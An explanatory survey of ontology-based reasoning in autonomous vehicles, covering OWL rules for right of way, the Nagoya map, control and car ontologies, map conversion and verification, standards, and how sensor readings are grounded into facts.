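# Ontology-Based Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicles: Turning Maps and Sensor Data into Facts a Car Can Reason Over

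## What it means for a car to reason over an ontology

In ontology-based decision-making, an autonomous vehicle's computer draws conclusions from written definitions and rules about roads, vehicles and traffic law. An ontology, in computer science, is a formal description of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them, in a vocabulary exact enough for a program to use. In a car, software turns sensor readings and map data into statements in that vocabulary, such as "car 1 is running on lane 12". Another program then applies the rules to these statements and concludes, for instance, that car 1 must stop. Researchers have built such systems since the early 2000s, some for self-driving cars and some to assist human drivers.

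A car in Nagoya is about to turn right at an intersection without traffic lights, while a second car drives straight towards it in the oncoming lane. Traffic in Japan keeps to the left, so the turn crosses the second car's path. Article 37 of Japan's Road Traffic Act, in the English version from Japanese Law Translation, forbids a vehicle turning right from obstructing vehicles that go straight or turn left, so the first car has to wait.

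Sensor readings alone don't determine which car must wait. Suppose the sensors of the ego vehicle (the one doing the reasoning) detect a car-sized object 30 metres ahead, moving at 40 kilometres an hour in the opposite direction. If the ego vehicle is turning right across the oncoming car's path, it must wait. The readings at that instant could be identical if the oncoming car were the one turning right, but then the oncoming car would have to wait. If the second car were on the crossing road, Article 36 would also be relevant. It protects vehicles approaching from the left, unless one road has priority or is clearly wider. To apply either rule, the ego vehicle needs information about which road each car is on, how the roads meet and where each car is going.

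In *Core Ontologies for Safe Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Ichise and colleagues explain that they use ontologies because cameras, lidar and radar can detect objects and lanes, but a vehicle needs a representation of knowledge to make sense of them. Armand, Filliat and Ibañez-Guzman (2014) make the same point with the example of a pedestrian in *Ontology-Based Context Awareness for Driving Assistance Systems*. A pedestrian standing at the kerb will probably step out if there is a crossing there and probably won't otherwise, though the sensor readings for the pedestrian may be the same in both cases.

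### Where the reasoning sits

Engineers usually split driving software into a chain of stages. Alharbi and Karimi describe most of them in *Towards Developing an Ontology for Safety of Navigation Sensors in Autonomous Vehicles*. Localisation estimates the car's position using satellite positioning and an inertial unit that measures the car's motion. Perception detects and tracks the things around the car using cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser beams) and radar (which uses radio waves). Planning chooses a route between two places, a behaviour such as changing lanes, and a trajectory, which is the local path the car will follow. A controller turns the trajectory into steering, acceleration and braking. Many designs also estimate what other road users will do next, in a step between perception and planning. Luettin, Monka and colleagues (2022) group this prediction step with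 scene understanding in *A Survey on Knowledge Graph-based Methods for Automated Driving*.

An ontology usually sits between perception and path planning, where it helps choose the car's behaviour. The Nagoya system of Zhao and colleagues adds another vehicle's velocity, position and heading to its stored knowledge of the map and the route. It then applies right-of-way rules and sends an answer such as "Stop" or "Give Way", rather than a steering angle, to the path planner, which changes the route or halts the car.

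A reasoner can work with so little geometry because a separate model handles the details. *A Comprehensive Review on Ontologies for Scenario-based Testing* (Zipfl, Koch and Zöllner, 2023) attributes this division to Regele, who proposed in 2008 that a car use a detailed, low-level model to plan trajectories and a sparse, high-level model to coordinate traffic, or decide who goes when. The high-level model leaves out the exact shapes and paths of objects because collision avoidance happens at the lower level. It contains lanes, sections of lanes and relations between them, with attributes such as length or speed. One of the relations marks two lane sections as conflicting, which means that they overlap and that cars on them could collide. In the Nagoya scene, this relation would link the path of the right turn to the oncoming lane, and a single "conflicts with" statement would replace two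 curves and their crossing point.

The saving depends on a later component checking that the way is clear, because "Go" from the high-level model means only that no traffic rule tells the car to wait.

### Facts, rules and a program to combine them

The usual language for writing these ontologies is OWL, the Web Ontology Language, which was developed for the web rather than for cars. A class is a kind of thing, such as Vehicle or Lane. An individual is one particular thing, such as the oncoming car or lane 12. A property links one individual to another (a car *is running on* a lane) or gives an individual a value (a car has a *velocity* of 40 kilometres an hour). A subject, a property and an object together make a fact, also called a triple, such as (car 1, is running on, lane 12).

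A program retrieves facts by sending a query, typically in a language called SPARQL. A query is a pattern with a gap in it, and the answer is whatever fills the gap. Zhao and colleagues use queries to look up the current road, the speed limit and the next lane.

Rules add facts that nobody has entered. Here is the one that Armand and colleagues wrote for stop signs, in SWRL, the Semantic Web Rule Language:

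`vehicle(?v1) ∧ StopIntersection(?stop1) ∧ isToReach(?v1,?stop1) → hasToStop(?v1,?stop1)`

Question marks mark variables, ∧ means "and", and the arrow separates the conditions from the conclusion. Under this rule, any vehicle about to reach a stop intersection has to stop there. The reasoner is the program that applies the definitions and rules to the facts and derives everything that follows.

A short rule like this becomes more useful when other rules can build on its conclusion, as in a scene that Armand and colleagues typed in by hand to try out their set of 14 rules. The ego vehicle is on a road with a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, 85 metres from a stop intersection, and a second car is 30 metres ahead of it. Under the rules, a car is about to reach something if it would get there within five seconds, which is 70 metres at that speed, and it is following another car if it is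 within three seconds, or 42 metres. At 85 metres, the ego vehicle is too far from the intersection for the stop rule alone to apply yet, but the second car is 55 metres away and has to stop. Another rule requires a vehicle to stop if it is following one that has to stop. The reasoner therefore adds the fact that the ego vehicle has to stop behind the second car, which no sensor measured and nobody entered for this pair of cars. Because the scene was typed in by hand, it tests only the logic and assumes perfect perception.

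Logicians divide such a knowledge base into a TBox ("terminological box"), which holds the general classes, properties and rules, and an ABox ("assertional box"), which holds particular individuals and the facts about them. In *Scene Understanding of Urban Road Intersections with Description Logic* (Hummel, Thiemann and Lulcheva, 2008), the TBox includes the rules that all highways are roads, that a lane belongs to exactly one road, and that a road has between one and six lanes. The ABox holds individuals such as a particular vehicle, arrow on the tarmac or kerb. As the car gets closer and the camera picks up more of the intersection, the program adds statements to the ABox without starting again. In the right-turn scene, Article 37 belongs in the TBox and the oncoming car in the ABox. At the next intersection, the car uses the same TBox with new facts.

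OWL reasoners work under the open-world assumption, which means they treat a statement they cannot prove as unknown rather than false. If the ABox contains no motorcycle behind the oncoming truck, the reasoner cannot conclude that there is none. In *Traveling Safely Through Intersections* (2023), Kanagawa Prefectural Police similarly warn human drivers turning right about oncoming motorcycles that other vehicles may hide.

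### Databases, maps, graphs and networks

Like an ontology, a database schema lists kinds of things and their attributes, but databases and ontology reasoners treat missing information differently. When an ordinary database returns no rows for "vehicles in the oncoming lane", the program using it normally assumes there are none. A reasoner treats the answer as unknown, which is safer but can block useful conclusions. Hummel and colleagues had this problem with their map, and had to add statements limiting the number of roads, lanes, dividers and junctions so that the reasoner could rule out extra ones. A reasoner also works out consequences that a schema by itself does not. Given that highways are one-way roads and that one-way roads have no U-turn lanes, it will reject a U-turn lane on a highway as a contradiction.

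A high-definition (HD) map records individual lanes, their markings and their connections, but not rules about who yields to whom. The ontology supplies the term "lane" and the rules, and the map can supply facts about particular lanes, as it does in the Nagoya system. Luettin and colleagues point out that such maps are not available everywhere and not always up to date. Errors in an outdated map can lead the car to wrong conclusions.

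Luettin and colleagues define a knowledge graph as an ontology, which serves as its schema, together with the data that people or programs have modelled according to it. For example, the definition of Lane belongs to the ontology. Lane 12, the car on it and the link between them are data, and together with the ontology they form a knowledge graph. Some writers use "knowledge graph" and "ontology" almost interchangeably.

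The internal state of a neural network that has learned to drive is a large array of numbers, and engineers generally cannot point to the one that stands for "must give way to car 2". Luettin and colleagues at Bosch write that the difficulty of interpreting and validating what a network has learned is a major drawback in safety-critical applications, and that standard deep learning cannot easily take in explicit knowledge such as traffic law. With an ontology, an engineer can read a triple, compare the rule behind it with the statute, and correct the triple or the rule. This makes the reasoning easier to inspect, but no more accurate than its inputs. If a car is assigned to the wrong lane, the reasoner can derive a wrong duty to yield even when its logic is correct.

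### From obstacles to right of way

The early work was about objects lying in the road. Schlenoff, Balakirsky and colleagues (2004), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Boeing, knew of no previous attempt to use ontologies for an autonomous vehicle's model of the world when they wrote *Using ontologies to aid navigation planning in autonomous vehicles*. Their scenario is a vehicle on a four-lane road with an object in its lane. Changing lanes always carries some risk, so it is worth doing to avoid a cinder block but not a newspaper, and the planner needs a way to tell the difference.

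In one design, the planner simulates possible actions. Whenever a simulated action ends in a collision, the planner sends the ontology component the type of vehicle, the type of object, the payload, the closing speed and any existing damage. A reasoner then rates the damage to the vehicle, its payload and the object separately, on a five-level scale from "None" to "Catastrophic". Another module converts these ratings into a penalty, and the planner picks the path with the lowest penalty. One axiom classifies the damage to the vehicle as moderate whenever a car hits a small dense object. Because a Toyota Corolla is a car and a brick is a small dense object, the reasoner can infer that a Corolla hitting a brick would suffer moderate damage, without a rule about Corollas or bricks.

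This work treats "obstacle" as a role rather than a kind of object, and of its ideas, this one has aged best. A crate of oranges is a serious obstacle to a moped but may not be one to a tank. Priority at an intersection works the same way. The oncoming car in Nagoya has right of way only in relation to a car turning across its path. Ontologies are good at recording such relations.

Schlenoff and colleagues also wanted an ontology for practical reasons, since one shared store of knowledge would be easier to maintain than rules scattered through many modules, and other vehicles might reuse it. They chose a description logic, the family of formal logics behind OWL, because its tools catch contradictions in the definitions and because it is fast, which mattered for a planner that might need damage estimates a few hundred times a second. But they soon found that the logic could not directly express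 "raise the damage by one level" and handled numbers poorly. Their first tests used invented situations, and they assumed that every object stood still and every collision was head-on.

By 2008 several groups were applying ontologies to traffic. Regele's two-level model dates from that year. In *Context-Aware Reasoning for Driver Assistance*, Fuchs, Rass and Kyamakya (2008) combined an ontology of driving scenes with traffic rules in a logic programming environment and built a prototype overtaking assistant. In Karlsruhe, Hummel and colleagues were trying to recognise the layout of city intersections. More than 20 years of fitting geometric models to camera images had not produced a method that worked on them, because much of an intersection lies outside the camera's view or behind other traffic, and the markings are often missing. Human drivers fill the gaps with what they know about how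 roads are built. Hummel and colleagues wanted to write this knowledge in a form that others could read and extend, rather than leave it in source code. Their reasoner could then use it to infer which lane the car was in.

Hummel and colleagues also made the most explicit case for description logic over its alternatives. Most description logics have algorithms that always finish and give the right answer, which Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, does not guarantee. Bayesian networks, which handle probabilities, have no variables and can describe only particular cases, so they cannot express a general rule about every right-turn lane. Hummel and colleagues conceded that description logic had limitations too. There was no settled way to include probability in the logic. Deduction could not propose a lane that no sensor or map had reported. Classical logic is also monotonic,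 meaning that new information never cancels an old conclusion. If the camera system first classifies an arrow as "straight ahead" and a second later as "right turn", the program has to remove the first statement itself and reason again.

*Traffic intersection situation description ontology for advanced driver assistance* (2011), by Hülsen and colleagues, made right of way its main subject. Its ontology covers intersections with several roads, lanes and vehicles and with different combinations of signs and lights. Zipfl and colleagues list "has to yield", "has right of way" and "has to stop" among its relations, which are the terms needed for the Nagoya scene. The reasoning was slow enough to affect the design of the surrounding software. In *Asynchronous real-time framework for knowledge-based intersection assistance* (2011), the simulated sensor data refresh in very short cycles while the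 knowledge base updates independently, and the assistance functions query it only once the reasoner has finished.

In 2014, Armand and colleagues at a French engineering school and the carmaker Renault thought that earlier frameworks either treated all road users as the same kind of object or ignored how they affect one another. They therefore included the rule about following a car that has to stop, and ran a trial on a real vehicle as it approached intersections under controlled conditions.

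## The map, control and car ontologies

The Nagoya system divides its knowledge among three ontologies. Zhao and colleagues published them in 2015, along with a map of part of Nagoya that uses the same vocabulary.

| Ontology | What it describes | Classes | Properties that link two individuals | Properties that give a value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map | Roads, intersections, lanes, traffic lights | 80 | 17 | 32 |
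| Control | Routes and driving actions | 35 | 15 | 2 |
| Car | Types of vehicle, and devices such as sensors and engines | 32 | 3 | 15 |

Each property name starts with a prefix that shows which ontology it comes from. In the map ontology, `map:turnLeftTo`, `map:goStraightTo` and `map:turnRightTo` link one piece of road to the piece that a car reaches by driving in that direction. If a route runs from piece A to piece B, a program can find out which way the car will go by looking up which of the three properties links them, without comparing headings. The right-of-way rules need this information. `map:relatedTrafficLight` links a lane to the lights that drivers in it should observe. Linking lights to lanes rather than whole intersections helps where neighbouring lanes have different lights, for instance when one lane has its own right-turn arrow.

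The control ontology represents a planned route as a chain of path segments, each a lane, turn, crosswalk or intersection. `control:nextPathSegment` links a segment to the one after it, and `control:pathSegmentID` gives each segment a number. The ontology also has terms for driving actions, such as `control:giveWay`, which expresses a duty to yield. The system derives this duty from right-of-way rules during the drive.

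In the car ontology, `car:isRunningOn` links a vehicle to the lane it is on. Other properties hold values such as a car's ID, length or velocity. Map facts can stay the same for months, but a `car:isRunningOn` fact is out of date as soon as the car enters another lane, so the software has to keep replacing it.

Answering many useful questions requires more than one ontology. To detect speeding, a program needs the car's velocity and current lane from the car ontology and the speed limit there from the map ontology. Zhao, Ichise and colleagues (2015) list speeding detection as one use of their knowledge base in *Ontologies for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*.

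The published map covers part of Tempaku, a ward of Nagoya. It contains 111 intersections, 127 road segments, 302 one-way lanes, 6 two-way lanes, 23 bus lanes, 4 crosswalks and 330 traffic lights. The whole dataset has 36,424 triples and 1,218 individuals. Four crosswalks is very few for 111 city intersections, so the map probably omits most crosswalks. Under the open-world assumption, a reasoner won't conclude that the unmapped crosswalks don't exist, but the car still can't use the map to anticipate them.

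### A stretch of road as triples

Zhao and colleagues illustrate their map with part of a road that they call MotoYagotoRoad. These are some of the facts about it:

```
MotoYagotoRoad          map:hasRoadSegment   YagotoIshizakaRS4
MotoYagotoRoad          map:hasRoadSegment   YagotoIshizakaRS5
MotoYagotoRoad          map:hasIntersection  YagotoIshizakaInt4_5
YagotoIshizakaRS4Lane1  map:isLaneOf         YagotoIshizakaRS4
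YagotoIshizakaRS4Lane2  map:isLaneOf         YagotoIshizakaRS4
YagotoIshizakaRS4       map:isConnectedTo    YagotoIshizakaInt4_5
YagotoIshizakaInt4_5    map:isConnectedTo    YagotoIshizakaRS5
```

RS stands for road segment. The last two lines assume, from the intersection's name, that it joins segments 4 and 5.

The dataset also includes a route of about 4.4 kilometres from the campus of the Toyota Technological Institute to the car park of an apartment building near Yagoto station. It has 140 path segments, numbered from zero, with an average length of about 31 metres. Suppose that a route runs along the stretch above, and that lane 1 of segment 4 is number 57 in the chain. Three more facts put a car on this route:

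```
YagotoIshizakaRS4Lane1  control:pathSegmentID    57
YagotoIshizakaRS4Lane1  control:nextPathSegment  YagotoIshizakaInt4_5
car1                    car:isRunningOn          YagotoIshizakaRS4Lane1
```

A program can now ask what comes next on the route with a two-line pattern:

```
car1   car:isRunningOn          ?lane
?lane  control:nextPathSegment  ?next
```

The first line finds the car's lane, and the second finds the next segment, YagotoIshizakaInt4_5. This individual belongs to the class of intersections, so the program can infer that the car is approaching one. It then follows `control:nextPathSegment` once more to find the piece of road beyond the intersection, and gets the direction of the manoeuvre from the map.

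Software could not answer these questions directly from a list of GPS points for the same route. A right turn at an intersection and a right-hand curve in the road can produce the same bend in the points, but only the turn can require the driver to wait for oncoming traffic. Two points three metres apart may lie in different lanes with different traffic lights. The software could recover this information by matching every point to a map. With path segments, it does the matching once, when it builds the route, and stores the result.

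GPS points record the exact shape of the path, which the car needs for steering. A chain of segments leaves that shape out, and the control ontology stores GPS positions only for the start and end of a path, so the path planner has to get the shape from another source.

### Converting a commercial map

In 2015, Zhao and colleagues constructed their map data themselves. A year later, members of the group wrote a program to do this. Zhao, Arakawa and colleagues describe it in *An Ontology based Map Converter for Intelligent Vehicles*. Public maps lacked details such as lanes and road signs, while commercial maps stored them in formats that a reasoner could not use. The group used the program to convert part of a high-precision map by the Japanese company ZENRIN, covering the roads around a university campus in Kyushu, into triples.

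First they had to extend the vocabulary, because the 2015 ontology could not express some distinctions in the commercial map. The extended version has 93 classes. It distinguishes acceleration lanes, deceleration lanes and lanes inside a junction, and it adds stop lines and arrow signals. New properties record which lane leads into or out of another, which signs apply to a lane, and whether a car may change lanes to the left or right.

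The conversion uses a file in JSON, a common text format for structured data, to match codes in the commercial map to ontology terms. In the published example, every record with a lane ID becomes a member of the class Lane. If its type code is 1, it also becomes an acceleration lane, and if the code is 2, a deceleration lane. An entry in the commercial map's speed-limit field becomes a value of `map:maxSpeedLimit`. A Python program reads the map, applies the mapping and writes the triples. One of the resulting lanes, number 00003, is inside a junction. It has coordinates for its entry and exit points and a link to the lane it leads to, number 00004.

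Because the correspondences are in a separate file, an engineer converting another supplier's map can rewrite that file and may be able to leave most of the program unchanged. The paper gives no accuracy figures. Zhao and colleagues suggest using the converted map as a reference for judging how well other programs detect signs and road markings, which makes sense only if the commercial map is correct.

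### One general ontology above several map formats

A carmaker that buys maps from more than one supplier has another problem, since suppliers describe the same road differently. In *Ontology-based Processing of Dynamic Maps in Automated Driving* (2020), Qiu, Ayara and Glimm, who worked at BMW Car IT and the University of Ulm, compare the format used by the map company HERE with the Navigation Data Standard (NDS). HERE divides a road into "segments" and NDS into "links", which is only a difference in naming, but other differences could mislead a car. HERE numbers lanes from left to right, while NDS numbers them from the kerb to the middle. On a three-lane carriageway in Germany, where traffic keeps to the right, lane 1 is therefore the fast lane in HERE and the slow lane in NDS.

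Their design has two levels. At the lower level, each map format has its own ontology, which keeps the supplier's terms and structure. The upper level is one general ontology with classes such as RoadPart and Lane. Transfer rules create individuals in the general ontology from those in a lower one. One rule, for example, creates a road part for every NDS link, with the same points and length as the link. It generates the road part's name from the link's name, so the same link always produces the same road part. Some transfer rules merge individuals. For instance, if two lane records have the same lane number and share a connection, a rule turns them into a single lane.

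Other rules derive relations between parts of the general map. For example, lane y is to the left of lane x if y is directly to the left of x. Lane z is also to the left of x if z is to the left of some lane that is directly to the left of x. The reasoner can apply this second rule repeatedly to relate lanes across a carriageway of any width, even though the map stores only immediate neighbours. The prototype uses the general map to tell the car when to change lanes to follow its route, and gives the steps and the reasons.

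Driving functions query only the general ontology. With two map formats and ten driving functions, engineers need two sets of transfer rules instead of up to twenty adapters. But if only one supplier records a useful detail, the general ontology needs a new term for it, or the detail is lost in the transfer.

In a shorter paper, *A Knowledge-Spatial Architecture for Processing Dynamic Maps in Automated Driving*, Qiu, Ayara and Glimm (2020) criticise earlier ontologies of intersections, including the Nagoya group's, for not generalising to different map formats and for ignoring the spatial arrangement of lanes. The first criticism is fair, as the 2016 converter handled only one supplier's map, but the second is less fair because the converter's output records how lanes connect at junctions.

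Some of the BMW rules depart from the open-world assumption. One classifies a lane as an end lane if the data contain no next lane. This is practical if the map is complete, but at the edge of the loaded area, the rule could classify a lane as an end lane just because the car hasn't loaded the next one yet.

### A window that moves with the car

The edge of the loaded area matters because high-definition maps are too large for a car to store in full. The BMW prototype keeps only the road inside a "spatial window" around the car. In the main example, the window reaches 5 kilometres ahead and 3 kilometres behind.

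Suppose the loaded map initially ends 6 kilometres ahead of the car. Each time the car receives a new position, a query adds up the lengths of the road parts that remain along the route. After 1 kilometre of driving, the total falls to 5 kilometres, and the query returns the number of the next map tile, a block of map data. The system loads the tile into a temporary store in the supplier's vocabulary. It then runs the transfer rules, adds the results to the general map and discards the temporary store. A parallel process looks for road parts that have left the window. Once the car has driven 3 kilometres, this process starts deleting the road where the trip began.

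Qiu and colleagues tested the prototype in a simulated drive with 63.75 square kilometres of map data, and the routine queries took less than 50 milliseconds on average. The test shows that the car's knowledge can stay small on a long trip, at least on a motorway, but not how well the window works in a dense city centre, where 5 kilometres of possible routes would include far more road.

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the raw map may contain errors, which the transfer rules would carry into the general map. A later query may also refer to a road that the system has already deleted, so they suggest keeping a cache of expired objects.

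### Keeping the map correct

Systems that depend on detailed maps are often criticized because the maps are expensive to make and go out of date. Automatic conversion reduces the cost, since nobody has to enter the triples by hand, but someone still has to survey the roads, and the conversion can introduce new errors.

In *Map Verification and Repairing Using Formalized Map Specifications*, Maierhofer, Ballnath and Althoff (2023) use formal logic to define 54 requirements for a correct map. For example, if the map lists one lane section as the successor of another, it must start where the other ends. Every traffic sign must be within 10 metres of a lane that refers to it. To find out how common errors are, they checked 671 public maps in CommonRoad, a format for research on motion planning. Only 47 met all the requirements, and their program automatically repaired the other 624.

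That is a poor result, though many of the errors may be small. The end of one lane section has to match the start of the next exactly, so a gap of a few centimetres counts as an error. But even a small gap can matter, because a planner may accept a path through it that leaves the road. The maps were also research material, so the failure rate may not apply to the commercial maps that carmakers buy.

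The results don't clearly show whether people or programs make better maps. Of the 32 hand-crafted maps, 14 passed, compared with 28 of the 203 maps from the traffic simulator SUMO. But the hand-crafted maps were smaller, which gave them fewer chances to fail, and they contained more than twice as many errors per lane section as the SUMO maps.

A repaired map is consistent but may still be wrong. When two lane sections don't meet, the program moves both ends to their average position, and when a sign is too far from its lane, the program moves the sign. If the sign was actually linked to the wrong lane, the repaired map will pass every check and still give the car the wrong speed limit. So the program also returns a list of the errors it found, so that somebody can look for the causes.

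Ontologies did badly at this job. On the 12 requirements that Maierhofer and colleagues tried in several logics, description logic took about 460 times as long as their own checker. It also has no variables, so it can't express complicated conditions on several map elements without an additional rule language. The open-world assumption can also hide errors. If every drivable area must have at least one neighbouring lane or area and the map lists none for one of them, an OWL reasoner will assume that the neighbour exists but is unlisted, so it won't report the missing entry that an engineer wants to find.

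Qiu's group had already built an ontology-based checker, but Maierhofer and colleagues point out that it covered only less critical errors, such as wrong attributes and connections. Ontologies may be more useful for describing errors once a program has found them. The vocabulary in *Map Quality Violation Ontology Figure* (2021) records which link or lane contains an error, along with context for repairing it.

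Consistency checks can't detect that a map is outdated. A map made before the city installed a stop sign may still satisfy all 54 requirements. To detect outdated maps, the car has to compare the map with the road, as Pauls (2024) proposes in *Continuous Verification and Safe Localization in Semantic High Definition Maps*, a dissertation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. The proposed system detects objects such as signs and traffic lights with a camera and lidar, matches them to the map, and classifies each map element as verified, changed or unseen.

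The third category is necessary because other traffic always hides something. If the car treated hidden elements as changed, it could never use the map, and if it treated them as unchanged, it might rely on a sign that is no longer there. Pauls's system can reliably verify a significant share of traffic lights and signs more than 50 metres ahead, which is a comfortable braking distance in a city. The remaining lights and signs still need to be verified, as do the traffic rules, which a camera can't see. Pauls outlines how a system could extend verification from a physical object to the rules that depend on it. Links such as `map:relatedTrafficLight` would help, because they record which lanes a change to a light affects.

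How quickly a map goes out of date depends on whether temporary changes count. Pauls cites a study in which Plachetka and colleagues compared a 2017 map with 2019 measurements of 127 kilometres of urban road. They found no lasting changes, but temporary changes affected 8.8% of the road's length, or about 11 kilometres. If these figures are typical, permanent changes are a smaller problem than the objection suggests, but temporary changes are a bigger one, and an annual map update would miss many of them.

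Temporary changes can go in the Local Dynamic Map, which combines permanent map data with temporary and fast-changing information. In *Towards a Semantically Enriched Local Dynamic Map*, Eiter, Füreder and colleagues (2016) proposed adding an ontology because much of the information in such a map is only implicit. A car could also build its map as it drives. Pauls didn't expect this to be feasible even in the medium term. But in *Learning from Maps*, a later dissertation from the same institute, Bieder (2026) lists perceiving map information on the fly among the uses of map perception, alongside localisation and checking stored maps.

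### Reuse and standards

Zhao and colleagues offered their ontologies for others to reuse and extend in 2015 and again in a 2017 journal paper. Their own group did so with the map converter, but there is little sign of development since. In May 2026, the download page, Tokyo Tech's *ADAS Ontology*, still had version 0.04, and its newest reference was from 2017. The EDM Council, a trade association for data management, also lists the Nagoya ontologies in its *Auto Ontology Resources*.

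The BMW work shows why reuse is difficult even for people who want it. Qiu, Ayara and Glimm submitted *Ontology-based digital map integration*, a fuller account of the two-level design, to the *Semantic Web* journal. In 2022, all three reviewers asked for major revisions. Two reviewers asked why the design didn't use GeoSPARQL, an existing standard for geographic data. One pointed out that Qiu and colleagues had renamed the classes of an ontology they said they were reusing. Programs match terms by their exact names, so data in the old vocabulary no longer fit the new one. The reviewers also found that the public files contained the general ontology but not the ones for the individual map formats, which outsiders would need to repeat the work.

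Different purposes also call for different ontologies. Zipfl and colleagues note that the classes and level of detail needed for test scenarios depend on the system under test. An ontology for a lane-keeping assistant may need the type of each lane marking, which would be unnecessary for deciding priority at intersections.

OpenXOntology, from the automotive standards organisation ASAM, is the broadest attempt at a common vocabulary. It covers roads, signs and signals, roadworks and diversions, road users, weather, and messages between vehicles and their surroundings. ASAM started the project because its own standards sometimes contradicted each other. OpenDRIVE, its format for road networks, and OpenSCENARIO, its format for traffic scenarios, had overlapping definitions of how to refer to a lane, which made it hard to link data in the two formats. The release includes an ontology in OWL,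 documentation and worked examples, but in August 2026 ASAM still listed its status as "Concept". It is intended for simulation, where engineers could use its shared labels to find and select test scenarios, rather than for making decisions in a moving car.

Other standard vocabularies cover related subjects. In *Ontology of autonomous driving based on the SAE J3016 standard*, Trypuz, Kulicki and Sopek present an ontology of the standard that defines the levels of driving automation. It separates ideas that the standard tends to run together, such as a role and the person who holds it. For example, a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. They built a new ontology because none of the existing ones they reviewed, including the Nagoya group's, covered the standard. Theirs can help settle who is responsible for which part of the driving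 task, but not which car goes first at an intersection. They also describe the Vehicle Signal Specification Ontology, which covers signals about the state of a car, such as dashboard warnings. It could supply standard names for some values in the car ontology, but it has no terms for lanes or right of way.

Work on shared ontologies was still active in 2026, mainly for simulation. GAIA-X4PLC-AAD's *Ontology Management Base* is a collection of ontologies from a German project on sharing automotive data. It became read-only on 12 February 2026, when maintenance moved to an industry association, the Automotive Solution Center for Simulation.

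## How sensor readings become facts, and what happens when they are wrong

Before a reasoner can apply any rule, software has to turn coordinates, distances and speeds into facts, a step called grounding. It has to work out which lane each vehicle is in, what each detected object is, and how these all relate to one another. The reasoner takes the results as true, so a mistake in grounding can carry over into everything it concludes.

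### From a position to a lane

In cities, satellite signals often bounce off buildings before they reach a car. Hummel (2009), in *Description Logic for Scene Understanding at the Example of Urban Road Intersections*, puts the standard deviation of the resulting position error at 15 metres for ordinary GPS and 5 metres for differential GPS, which uses corrections from a reference station. City lanes are only about 3 metres wide, so these positions are too uncertain to identify the car's lane.

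Map matching narrows down the car's position by combining the satellite position with readings from motion sensors and assuming that the car is on a road. The software then moves the estimate onto the road that best fits the car's recent path, the layout of the network and the driving restrictions. In Hummel's experiments this identified the road but not the lane, so Hummel left finding the lane to the reasoner. The software created an individual called "egolane" and recorded it as part of the matched road. Because the map listed every lane of that road, the reasoner could infer that egolane was one of them, but not yet which one.

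A road marking can show which lane a car is in. In one of Hummel's scenes, a car leaves an intersection in Karlsruhe on Bertholdstraße, and the camera data include a dashed line, 12 centimetres wide, on one side of its lane. According to the German road-building rules in the ontology, a line of this kind separates two lanes for motor vehicles, so there must be another lane on that side. The road has only two lanes, so this identifies the car's lane. If the camera had reported the line on the wrong side, the same reasoning would have identified the wrong lane.

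### From a detection to an individual

For each detected object, the software creates an individual, assigns it to a class and attaches the measurements. In the system of Armand and colleagues, every individual has a distance from the ego vehicle, and a pedestrian also has a value for whether they are on the road. *Beyond Retrieval Relevance* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent version from Tsinghua University and the carmaker Xiaomi. Each road user keeps the same number from one camera frame to the next, so that the system doesn't treat one car as two. The system also records the time of each position, velocity, acceleration and heading.

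The same problem arises when two sensors detect the same thing. Suppose the map lists three roads at a junction and the camera reports the road that the car is on. If the software treats all four names as different things, it will count four roads instead of three. OWL avoids this error because it doesn't assume that different names mean different things. But for the same reason, the reasoner can't count the map's three roads, since two of them might be one road with two names. Hummel solves this by stating that individuals from the same sensor are all different, and letting the reasoner infer which individuals from different sensors are the same.

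### From a number to a relation

Relations such as "is following" usually depend on a threshold. Armand and colleagues use two cars 90 metres apart to explain why a fixed distance doesn't work. At 30 kilometres an hour, the rear car takes 10.8 seconds to cover that distance, so the car in front hardly affects it, but at 90 kilometres an hour it takes only 3.6 seconds. (The paper incorrectly gives these times as 6 and 2 seconds, but the argument still holds.) The distance threshold therefore has to grow with speed, which is why they state it as a time, such as 3 seconds for following another vehicle.

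The arithmetic error changes whether the faster car counts as following the one in front. It would at the printed figure of 2 seconds but not at the correct figure of 3.6 seconds, because the limit is 3 seconds, or 75 metres at that speed.

In their hand-typed scene, however, Armand and colleagues calculated the 42-metre threshold for following from the speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour rather than the car's speed. A car travelling at 10 kilometres an hour therefore counts as following another that is 15 seconds ahead, while a car travelling at 80 counts as following only when the gap is less than 2 seconds. As printed, the rule also compares only the two cars' distances from the ego vehicle, without checking which car is in front or whether they share a lane. A working system needs those conditions too, and each depends on another fact that grounding can get wrong.

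Values close to a threshold cause a different problem. If a car keeps a steady gap of 42 metres, right at the threshold for "is following", and the sensor is accurate to half a metre, the relation may appear and disappear from one update to the next, along with any duty to stop behind the car in front. Engineers commonly prevent this flickering with two thresholds. The relation might begin at 42 metres and end only at 47, although it would then sometimes last longer than it should. Slow updates can also delay a relation. In the trial by Armand and colleagues, the GPS receiver delivered two positions a second and the reasoner ran after each one. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels 7 metres between updates, so a relation could begin up to 7 metres late.

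### Queries over the last few moments

Averaging over a short period also reduces flicker. The Nagoya group did this in a speed warning that uses C-SPARQL, an extension of SPARQL for streams of timestamped facts. A stream query runs repeatedly over a moving window of recent facts, instead of once over stored facts like an ordinary query. The speed warning's query compares the car's average speed over the past 500 milliseconds with the limit of the current path segment.

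Suppose the limit is 50 kilometres an hour and the window contains readings of 49, 52, 49, 53 and 52. A warning based on single readings would go off, stop and go off again. The average is 51, so the query reports speeding once. Averaging delays the warning slightly. If the car is accelerating steadily at 2 metres per second squared, the average is about 1.8 kilometres an hour below its present speed. Averaging doesn't help if the software has matched the car to the wrong road, because the query will then use the wrong limit.

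The Local Dynamic Map holds the data needed for questions that involve many vehicles and the traffic lights. It has four layers. The first contains roads and other permanent features, and the second adds landmarks, roadside radio stations and detailed lane layouts. The third contains weather, traffic jams and traffic light phases, and the fourth contains moving road users. Vehicles and roadside stations broadcast their state every 100 milliseconds to keep the map current.

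In the version that Eiter and colleagues designed in 2016, one program rewrites these messages as facts in the ontology's vocabulary. Another adds relations that the messages don't contain. For example, if the outlines of two lanes intersect, it adds the fact that the lanes are adjacent. Eiter and colleagues tried out the queries about permanent data on an intersection in Vienna, but had not finished the part for live traffic.

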